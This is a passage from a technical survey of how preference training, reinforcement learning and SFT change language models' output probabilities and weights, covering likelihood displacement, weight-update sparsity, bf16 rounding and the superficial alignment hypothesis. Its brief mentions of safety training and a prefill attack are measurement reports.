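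The effect can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of replies to unsafe prompts, then used DPO to favour refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so most pairs only trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. More training on the original pairs would probably have made the drop larger.

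### The squeezing effect

Chosen responses can also lose probability because training pushes down on a rejected response that was already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. A step of size s that lowers a rejected token's log-probability changes that token's logit by −s(1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. It raises every other token's logit by s times that token's own probability, so the most probable token gets the largest boost. With s = 1, the result might be:

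| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.890 |
| Another candidate | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.087 |
| Chosen | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.021 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The chosen token's logit rises, but its probability nearly halves because the most likely token's logit rises much more. DPO also pushes the chosen token up directly, which this example leaves out, so whether its probability rises or falls overall depends on which effect is stronger.

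Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked several kinds of response to the same prompts. Over eight epochs of DPO, the margin kept growing while the chosen responses, the rejected responses and paraphrases of both became less probable. The probability of the paraphrases of chosen responses fell even faster than that of the chosen responses, so the lost probability was not going to them. The total log-probability of the model's most probable tokens at each position of the chosen response rose from −113 to −63, so training had mostly strengthened outputs that were already probable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports similar squeezing in Pythia-410M, and finds that responses that were already improbable lost a disproportionate amount of probability.

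Squeezing is strongest when the rejected response is already improbable, as it often is when a person or another model wrote it. Ren and Sutherland therefore tried SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. At first this made the model slightly worse, and it won 47% of comparisons with a model from the usual pipeline. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

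### When a falling probability matters

Some decline is to be expected. Averaged over responses sampled from the base model,

E[Δ(y)] = −KL(base‖fine-tuned),

which is never positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument from this relation that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. But the relation covers everything the base model might write. Chosen responses can gain if the others lose more, as they did in Razin and colleagues' subsets with low scores. The argument is more persuasive when SFT has just trained the base model to imitate the chosen responses, because they then resemble its typical output. A sensible check is whether the chosen responses fall less than fresh samples from the base model do.

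*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the decline to the form of DPO's KL penalty. The paper proves that DPO's loss also corresponds to a problem that penalises drift only on the training responses. At that problem's optimum, every training response has at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that does not force this reduction.

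When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, 99.63% of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 51.8% after one epoch to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed near 51%.

The fall in log-probabilities under DPO was therefore a poor guide to summary quality after one epoch, when the DPO model was no worse than the SquaredPO model, but the DPO model's summaries did get worse later. SquaredPO avoided this decline but did not improve much on the starting model. Its log-probabilities look better, but by this test of summary quality its result is closer to too little change than to success.

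Other attempts to control the chosen and rejected probabilities separately have not clearly produced better models either. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with several alternatives, including losses that independently raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's. After careful tuning, the alternatives did about as well as DPO or worse.

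The harm from displacement also depends on the task. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where a prompt can have many good answers. In mathematics, few responses are correct, so probability that leaves a correct one is more likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning.

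### Correct answers in reinforcement learning

RLVR can have the same problem, because many versions of it also lower the probability of incorrect responses. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. They made one update on one question at a time, then computed the average Δ of that question's correct responses. This average was small for many questions and negative for some. The incorrect responses to these questions were often nearly correct, or gave the right answer in the wrong format. Penalising them also penalised steps they shared with the correct responses.

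When the researchers removed the penalty on incorrect responses, Δ generally rose much more than with ordinary GRPO, but average performance on mathematics benchmarks was 1.3% lower. A larger Δ for correct responses is therefore not always better, and developers should not treat it as the goal of training.

The log-probability of correct responses can still give an early warning of collapse. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models to answer questions with a search engine. Between about steps 60 and 120, the reward rose while the log-probability of correct responses slowly fell. Both can happen at once if the model is right more often but spreads its probability over more correct responses. After step 120 the log-probability dropped sharply, and training later collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect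 responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, so training was penalising good searches. The researchers stabilised training by adding a penalty that applies only when a response's log-probability falls.

### Pushing down harmful text

For harmful text, the developer wants Δ to be negative. The staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* suppressed unsafe tokens far more than standard DPO did, even deep in a response. A common test of preference training measures how often the model gives the safe response in a held-out pair a higher probability than the unsafe one. The staged method scored only one to three percentage points higher than standard DPO on this test, but its average rate of harmful responses across three safety benchmarks unlike the training data was 9.9%, compared with 23.5% for standard DPO.

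Suppression deep in a response should matter most when an attacker writes the harmful opening for the model. On Qwen3-8B, this attack succeeded 60.0% of the time after standard DPO and 23.5% after staged training. Measuring suppression doesn't show what the model writes instead, so the researchers also tested ordinary requests. The staged models almost never refused harmless prompts, and they scored within about three points of the standard models on knowledge and common-sense tests, so the lost probability apparently did not go to blanket refusals or nonsense.

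All of these measures depend on correct labels. Before training, the researchers used a language model to check two popular safety datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the safer of two responses. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because the labels reflected helpfulness. With labels like these, a model could become less safe even if Δ was positive for chosen responses and negative for rejected ones.

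### Swapping tokens between the models

Log-probabilities show which way a model moved on a given text, but not whether the movement changes its final answers. *Sparse but Critical* tests this by having the base model and the RLVR-trained model write a solution together. The procedure is:

1. Pick one model as the main writer, and set a threshold ε for the JS divergence.
2. Give both models the text so far and compute the JS divergence between their next-token distributions.
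3. If it is above ε, sample the next token from the other model. Otherwise, sample it from the main writer.
4. Add the token to the text and return to step 2. Once the number of swaps reaches a set budget, let the main writer finish alone.
5. Check the answer, then repeat the test with a different budget.

With the base model as the main writer, the test shows how much of the trained model's skill a few of its tokens can supply. The reverse test, with the trained model as the main writer, shows how easily the base model's tokens can remove that skill. On AIME 2024, the results for the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B and its two trained versions were:

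| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Swaps per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

These counts include only swaps that changed the token. On the following year's competition, swapping in 13 SimpleRL tokens per response raised the base model's score from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the 12.7% that SimpleRL scored alone.

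The gains are strong evidence that training changed these tokens in a useful direction, since random disruption would not triple a model's accuracy. The reverse test is weaker evidence, because any unexpected token might make a solution fail. But the team found that the inserted base tokens were mostly plausible, and many would look interchangeable with the originals to a human reader.

Accuracy changed gradually in both directions as the budget grew, so the improvement did not depend on one decisive token. The trained model reads the whole text before choosing each token, so 38 well-placed tokens can provide a lot of guidance. The small number of swaps therefore does not mean that the base model needed only a few lucky guesses to succeed.

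Most of these tokens were already likely under the base model. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL, and it was already first about 30% of the time. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

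RLVR therefore mainly changed the order of existing candidates, though the team notes that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still have mattered. This overlap alone is not a sign of success, because a model that had learned to prefer the worst of the same three candidates would have it too.

### How swapping might explain a failed run

The team examined only successful runs, so applying the test to a failed one means extrapolating from their results. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores no better than its base model, even though the two diverge strongly at many positions. If inserting the fine-tuned model's tokens doesn't raise accuracy at any budget, the problem is probably wrong change. If accuracy first rises with the budget and then falls, some of the new choices may help while others hurt.

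If training changed too little, ordinary swapping has almost no effect, because both models usually pick the same token. The researcher can instead find the few positions where training noticeably raised some token's probability and insert that token every time. For example, if training raised the right token's probability from 0.05 to 0.10, sampling would still miss it nine times out of ten. An improvement that appears only with these insertions suggests that the model moved in the right direction, but not far enough. As a control, the researcher should also insert other plausible tokens at the same positions. If those help just as much, the improvement does not come from what the model learned.

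A lack of gain can also be misleading, because the fine-tuned model may have learned a method that the base model cannot carry out even when given good tokens. The reverse test helps because the fine-tuned model generates most of the tokens. If its accuracy rises when the base model's tokens replace its own at high-divergence positions, the choices it learned there were probably harmful; if accuracy falls, those choices were probably useful and the fault lies elsewhere.

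## What does the weight change show?

The weight update contains everything that training changed, including changes that no test prompt revealed. Comparing output probabilities can miss such changes because the result depends on the text the researcher chooses. Computing the weight update is quick and doesn't require running either model, but the millions or billions of small numbers in it are hard to interpret.

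### Measures of an update

The relative norm, ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F, is the size of the update ΔW as a fraction of the size of the weights W. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the seven pairs of pretrained and instruction-following models that Altaf measured, the relative norm ranged from 1.2% to 12.7%. For models that had continued training on large amounts of code or mathematics, it was between 89% and 156%. Stages of a single pipeline can also differ widely. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, SFT changed the weights by 9.8%, DPO by 0.4% and the final reinforcement learning stage by 0.3%.

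Sparsity is the share of weights that have the same value before and after training. A researcher can compute sparsity or the relative norm for the whole model, or for each layer or type of matrix within a layer to see where the weights changed.

Rank measures describe an update's shape. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which turns one direction in the input into one direction in the output. A component's singular value is its strength, and the square of that value is its energy. The energies add up to the squared Frobenius norm. Real updates have almost as many components as their dimensions allow, so researchers use softer measures of how many components matter. Suppose a 100-by-100 update has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1:

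| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | singular values that are at least 1% of the largest | 100 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares | 88 |
| 90% energy rank | fewest components that hold 90% of the energy | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σp², where p is each component's share of the energy | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | total energy divided by the largest component's energy | 2.0 |

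This update uses either all of its directions or about two of them, depending on the measure. Researchers often divide these values by the largest possible rank to compare matrices of different shapes. The largest possible rank here is 100, so the stable rank of about 2 becomes about 0.02.

Two updates can have the same shape but point in different directions. To compare directions, Altaf takes the 16 strongest output directions of each update as the columns of two matrices, U_A and U_B, and computes ‖U_Aᵀ U_B‖²_F / 16. This overlap is 1 if both sets span the same space. For random directions in a space of m dimensions, it averages 16/m.

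### Reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten public models with their predecessors from before reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while the SFT stages they examined left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

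Reinforcement learning changed few weights, and the changes were spread evenly across layers and matrix types, except for the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The updates were also nearly full rank, at 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum, so they were not confined to a small subspace.

Training can succeed even when sparsity is high. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, kept 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 training steps. Sparsity also doesn't reliably identify the training method, because the ranges for different methods overlap. In the models listed in *Sparsity Curse*, RLVR left between 46.5% and 85.7% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left between 2.3% and 60.4%.

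The exact percentages depend heavily on how close two values must be to count as equal. Mukherjee and colleagues allow a difference of up to 0.00001. In bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format, the gap between neighbouring values is proportional to the size of the number, so a weight of 0.0001 can move by twenty gaps and still count as unchanged. For one of their models, Eurus-7B-KTO, the share of weights counted as unchanged was 96.0% with this tolerance and 71.8% with one a thousand times stricter.

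*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted unchanged weights again, this time treating two bf16 values as equal only if they are identical. Reinforcement learning still left far more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than SFT did (0.6% to 18.8%). But the figures for individual models were lower than in *Sparsity Curse*, which uses the fixed tolerance. The unchanged share fell from 77.4% to 53.8% for DeepScaleR-1.5B and from 70.3% to 45.5% for DeepCoder-1.5B.

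### Why the updates are sparse

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training text. Reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it is already likely to produce, so they argue that little has to change. They found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar responses left only about 7% unchanged. However, some of these models came from different developers, who may also have used different settings.

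Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested the explanation with those settings fixed. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities. The training text came from either the student or the teacher. At a learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, of 0.00001, 85% to 90% of the weights stayed the same. At 0.00005, 52% to 60% did. The source of the text made much less difference, and training on the teacher's text always left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's.

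This is strong evidence that the learning rate matters more than the source of the text, at least in distillation. It also shows that sparsity is a poor indicator of success. With one of the two training objectives, average accuracy on the target tasks was 71% to 73% at both learning rates, even though far more weights changed at the higher one.

Learning rates matter so much because of rounding. Near 0.02, bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to a different value. Adam, the usual optimiser, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is common in reinforcement learning, it would take about twenty steps in the same direction to change the stored value.

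Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured weight changes in five models during RLVR. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. Developers usually choose higher learning rates for SFT, so more of its updates are large enough to change the rounded value. In reinforcement learning, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so Miahi and Belilovsky could not simply raise the rate.

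These figures are for single steps. Over a whole run, small steps can add up, because most training programs keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights (fp32) and round only when they use it. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that rounding cannot explain the sparsity by itself. They propose that reinforcement learning consistently makes larger changes to certain parts of a pretrained model, and that rounding then hides the small changes elsewhere. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it vanishes in a more precise format. Both results are consistent with either explanation, rounding alone or rounding combined with uneven changes.

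Rounding may explain more of the unchanged weights than Zhu and colleagues allow. Steps add up only if they mostly go in the same direction. If 3,000 steps of 0.000001 had random signs, they would typically move a weight by about 0.000055, not quite enough to change the stored value of a weight of 0.02. Many weights could therefore look unchanged after a long run even if training did not favor particular locations.

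There is good evidence that the locations of the changed weights are not random. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance.

It is less clear why training favours these locations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the geometry of the pretrained model explains it. They found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest components and to change small weights instead. But small weights also have the lowest rounding thresholds, so rounding would produce part of this pattern. They also scrambled the weights of some layers without altering what the model computes, and the overlap in those layers fell to chance. This ties the locations to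 the pretrained weights, but scrambling also changes which positions hold small weights, so the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

It also isn't clear that training needs these particular weights. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models matched or slightly outperformed the originals, and more than 90% of their weights were the same. But *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) finds that training a randomly chosen subset of weights is also enough for RLVR, although smaller subsets need higher learning rates.

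Successful runs can learn the same task while changing the weights in unrelated directions. *Sparsity Curse* compares pairs of models that started from the same base model and both learned mathematics through RLVR. In nearly every layer, the cosine between their updates was close to zero. A researcher therefore cannot judge a new run by whether its update points the same way as a successful run's. Averaging two such models produced a model that was worse at mathematics, whereas averaging two SFT models helped.

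### Rank needs a comparison with noise

The near-full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues report might suggest that an update is diffuse, like random noise. Altaf had the same impression at first. In an SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97% of the singular values were at least 1% of the largest. The figure was 99.6% for pure noise, which was the difference between two random initialisations of the model.

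Stable rank gave a very different answer. A random m-by-n matrix has a stable rank close to mn/(√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the maximum if the matrix is square. The SFT update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both results are correct because the update, like the 100-by-100 example, had a few strong components and a long tail of weak ones. The threshold count mostly measures the tail, and stable rank depends on the strongest component.

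To test whether this shape is related to what a model learns, Altaf trained the same model on several kinds of text. The SFT data was 10,000 instructions with answers. The alternatives were Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. All four runs used about the same number of tokens and the same optimiser settings. The table also includes two DPO runs that started from the SFT model. Ranks are fractions of the maximum, averaged over the model's matrices.

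| Matrix | Threshold count | Stable rank | Energy in the strongest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 0.973 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia update | 0.972 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Code update | 0.975 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Scrambled-text update | 0.941 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| DPO update | 0.966 | 0.053 | 5.8% |
| DPO update, half the preferences swapped | 0.967 | 0.055 | 5.7% |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.178 | 2.2% |
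| Random noise | 0.996 | 0.436 | 0.6% |

Instruction data did not give the weight update a distinctive shape. The most concentrated update came from scrambled text, which teaches a model little beyond how often words occur, so a concentrated update does not show that the model learned something specific and useful. Altaf tested whether the scrambled-text result arose because training mainly pushed the model towards frequent words, but the SFT and code updates also tended to push it that way.

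The data had more effect on the directions of the update. Two SFT runs with different random seeds and data samples overlapped by 0.32, while SFT overlapped with Wikipedia training by 0.22 and with code training by 0.20. Random directions would overlap by about 0.04. The gap was wider in a second model, SmolLM2-360M, where the two SFT runs overlapped by 0.51 and SFT overlapped with training on other kinds of text by 0.13 or less. The directions therefore depend partly on the training data, but even updates from unrelated texts overlap much more than expected by chance.

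### The same size with opposite results

The random-update test mentioned earlier gives the clearest evidence that an update's size cannot show what a model learned. Post-training had changed the weights of the model, Qwen3-0.6B, by 12.7%. Altaf made random updates that matched the size of the real one in each attention and feed-forward matrix, then measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

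| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained | 59.5% |
| Pretrained + random update, first draw | 4.1% |
| Pretrained + random update, second draw | 4.8% |
| Pretrained + random directions with the real singular values | 5.8% |
| Instruct (pretrained + real update) | 64.5% |
| Instruct + random update | 11.9% |

The update in the fourth row had the same singular values as the real one, and therefore matched it in size, stable rank and every other rank measure. It differed only in direction, and it ruined the model.

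The comparison between the pretrained and instruct models is less clean because the pretrained model saw eight worked examples first, while the instruct model used its normal chat format. A version with the real update scored only 19.9% when Altaf gave it the pretrained model's prompt, largely because it wrote long answers that hit the length limit. Of the answers it finished, 42% were right, compared with 7% to 8% for the randomly altered models. The test covers one small model and one task, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

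Measuring the rank of the full weight matrices instead of the update does not help either. The effective rank changed by 0.13% with the real update and by about 0.5% with the random ones. A nearly constant rank, which Wu and colleagues took as evidence of superficial post-training, is therefore equally compatible with a ruined model.

A random update is an extreme case, since no training run would produce one. Altaf's DPO experiment is closer to a real failure. One run trained on 10,000 preference pairs. The control run used the same pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of them, so there was no overall preference to learn. Both runs used the same model, texts and amount of training.

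| | Real preferences | Half swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Size of update (Frobenius norm) | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Stable rank | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| Direction overlap with the real run | 0.28 (second seed) | 0.27 |
| Held-out pairs with the chosen response preferred | 65% | 51% |

Only the first run learned the preferences. With about 190 held-out pairs, the standard error is around 3.5 percentage points, so the first run's 65% is clearly better than guessing, but the control's 51% is not. No weight measure in the table distinguishes the two runs. The first run's update overlapped with the control's almost exactly as much as it did with the update from another run on real preferences, which reached 74% on the held-out pairs.

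Some similarity was to be expected, because the control shared the unswapped half of its pairs with the real run. Preference learning was also weak even in the successful run, whose average training loss of 0.69 was about the same as an untrained model's. Stronger training might separate the updates more, and comparing 16 directions per matrix could miss a small but important difference. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use these measures to diagnose a failed run, because such a run is likely to involve weak learning.

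The size and shape of an update mostly reflect the training procedure, including the learning rate, the number of steps and the training texts. They can't show that the model learned what the developer intended. A larger update isn't necessarily better. Altaf raised the instruct model's GSM8K score by shrinking its whole update.

Tracking a known edit has a similar weakness. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of SOLAR-10.7B so that its average answer fell from 126.5 to 72.1 tokens. Later SFT brought the average back to 128.2, even though fine-tuning restored at most 0.1% of the altered weight component in any of their answer-length experiments.

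### When rounding erases the update

Weight change is conclusive in one case, when the weights did not move, because the model then cannot have learned anything. Altaf ran into this problem in an early round of experiments that stored the weights themselves in bf16. Between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, and the "update" Altaf measured came from rounding.

Suppose each training step should raise a weight of 0.02 by 0.00002. With fp32 weights, four steps raise it by 0.00008, which is enough to change its value even after rounding to bf16. With bf16 weights and no higher-precision copy, the weight rounds back to its starting value after the first step. Every later step starts from that same value and rounds back too, so even a thousand steps leave the weight unchanged.

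Lowering the learning rate then slows training more than one might expect, because each step becomes smaller and fewer weights move at all. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) derives that the expected progress per step is roughly proportional to the square of the learning rate in this range. Halving the rate therefore cuts progress to about a quarter, compared with half for fp32 weights.

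The best learning rate therefore depends on the number format. When Chen and colleagues trained more of a model's layers at once, the best rate was inversely proportional to the number of layers with fp32 weights, but to the square root of that number with bf16 weights. Going from one layer to sixteen would mean dividing the rate by 16 with fp32 and by 4 with bf16. A developer who applied the fp32 rule to bf16 weights would set the rate to a quarter of its best value and, by the square law, make about a sixteenth of the progress per step.

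Keeping an fp32 copy of the weights prevents updates from being lost permanently, but in reinforcement learning they can still take effect late. Many systems train the fp32 weights and generate responses with a separate bf16 copy. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the weights in the bf16 copy of Qwen3-1.7B changed at each step. The responses came from a model effectively 50 to 150 steps out of date.

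On 64 logic puzzles, a single training step raised accuracy from 17% to 84% when the fp32 weights generated the answers, but the bf16 copy stayed at 19% over three steps. A developer who looked only at the copy's answers would wrongly conclude that training had done nothing.

Gao and Gao's remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. A small change then has a small chance of showing up instead of none. The training loss must also use the same rounded copy that generated the responses, because several of their runs collapsed when it didn't. With both changes, accuracy was higher by more than one point in 18 of 25 matched comparisons and lower in one, and the average gain was 6.1 points.

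To check for erased updates, the developer saves a copy of the weights before training and, after some training, counts how many of the trainable weights still have exactly the same value. The count should use the weights that the optimiser updates, in their original precision. In Altaf's later runs, which kept the weights in fp32, at most about one in 100,000 was unchanged. If most of the developer's weights are unchanged, they should switch to fp32 weights or stochastic rounding before drawing any conclusion about the data or the training method.

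The same count of unchanged weights is harder to interpret for a released bf16 model. In OLMo 2 1B, 39% of the weights were unchanged after the DPO stage and 52% after the reinforcement learning stage, but this may only mean that the changes were too small to survive rounding when the developers saved the model. Many successful RLVR models have a higher share of unchanged weights.

If a separate copy generates responses during reinforcement learning, the developer should also compare that copy with the optimiser's weights on the same text. The standard check will not detect a delay, because both sets of probabilities it compares come from rounded weights. In Gao and Gao's runs, the difference measured by the standard check stayed near 0.01 nats per token, while the difference between the fp32 weights and the bf16 copy grew to between 0.10 and 0.45. With ordinary rounding, the saved fp32 weights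 sometimes scored 12 to 50 points below the bf16 copy, so a developer who tests the fp32 file could mistake a successful run for a failure.

Finally, the developer should confirm that the two models are related. Altaf found that the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B did not descend from the main released version of the pretrained model. The cosine between their weights was 0.00, compared with 0.995 between the SFT model and its true parent, which the developers had published separately. The difference between the unrelated models still looked like an ordinary update, with a stable rank of 0.077 compared with 0.080 for the real update.

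## Does a small change mean that training failed?

A fine-tuned model's weights or output probabilities may differ only slightly from the base model's, but that alone doesn't show that training failed. Since 2023, a number of researchers have argued that successful post-training usually changes a model only a little, because the pretrained model already has most of the abilities the developer wants. If they are right, a developer can't tell whether a change is too small without knowing how large a change the task requires.

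### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which style or format to use with people. They inferred that a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model "sufficiently".

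To test this, they created LIMA by training the pretrained model LLaMA 65B with SFT on only 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and wrote most of the rest themselves, aiming for varied questions and answers in a uniform style. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a version of LLaMA 65B trained on 52,000 examples.

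This evidence is indirect, since it shows only that a small amount of data can have a large effect. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how the model itself changed. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token, and checked how the pretrained Llama-2-7B ranked each of those tokens given the same preceding text. The pretrained model ranked 77.7% of them first and 92.2% in its top three. The rest were mostly stylistic words such as "However" and "Remember", or openings of refusals. The pretrained model would also have chosen most of the words that carried the facts of an answer.

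Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without any training. Their prompt, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three example answers in the style of a polished assistant, 1,011 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The averages were:

| Pretrained model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Developer's post-trained version |
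|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |

For Llama-2-7B, the prompt closed about 91% of the gap between the untrained and post-trained models. For the other two models, the prompt did better than post-training.

The prompting result is stronger evidence than the token counts. In the token comparison, the pretrained model is given text that the chat model has already written, so it doesn't have to produce the earlier tokens itself. A small share of changed tokens can also matter a great deal, as the token swaps in *Sparse but Critical* showed. With URIAL, by contrast, the pretrained model writes the whole answer. But most of the prompts were open-ended requests where good style helps, and Lin and colleagues warn that coding, mathematics and interactive agent tasks may still need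 training.

### Objections to the early evidence

A forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, criticises LIMA's evaluation, mainly because Zhou and colleagues relied on people's preferences and reported no standard benchmarks. It also objects to counting ties with wins. LIMA's answer was better than GPT-4's in 18% of comparisons, and GPT-4's was better in 57%. Assuming that preferences follow a normal distribution, the post estimates that LIMA would win 29% of comparisons with GPT-4, 45% with Bard and 54% with DaVinci003 if ties were impossible.

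These figures still look respectable for a model trained on 1,000 examples, and a commenter pointed out that GPT-4 was the best model available at the time. The post's criticism of the safety test is harder to answer. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but the researchers wrote most of those prompts themselves and did not test the other assistants on them. An 80% success rate would also be far too low for many uses. In the comments, the post's author concedes that the corollary never defines "sufficiently", so 80% might count.

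Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, supplied the missing benchmarks. They trained pretrained Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models with SFT on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Performance P kept rising with the number of examples D and roughly followed a power law:

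P ∝ D^(1/b).

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The law must eventually fail because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but it fitted the tested range. Within that range, there was no sign that a few examples would exhaust the benefit of training.

They also classified the wrong answers. With about 100 examples, the models had largely learned the required format, but reasoning errors continued to fall with 1,000 examples and with the full training set. A developer who only glanced at the answers after 100 examples might think training was finished.

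Preference tests can hide the same problem. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 46.5% for the mathematics copy. Yet when GPT-4o judged their answers with LIMA's evaluation prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time.

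### Can post-training add knowledge?

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn facts that were not in its pretraining data. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training cutoff. For each event, they wrote a direct question about the new fact and a multi-hop question that required using the fact in one more reasoning step. They compared the pretrained model with a copy they had first trained to reason through multi-hop questions about older events.

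| Percentage correct | Pretrained: direct | Pretrained: multi-hop | Reasoning copy: direct | Reasoning copy: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the events | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| After SFT on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Both models clearly learned new facts from SFT, although their scores on the direct questions partly reflect memorisation, because they were trained on those same questions. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning made the model better at absorbing new knowledge. The evidence for this is weaker than the final scores suggest, because the reasoning copy started ahead. On multi-hop questions, SFT raised the pretrained model's score by 25 points and the reasoning copy's by 28. The difference is much larger when the event is in the prompt, at 22 points against 44. Training in reasoning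 therefore seems to have mainly helped the model use facts it can read in the prompt.

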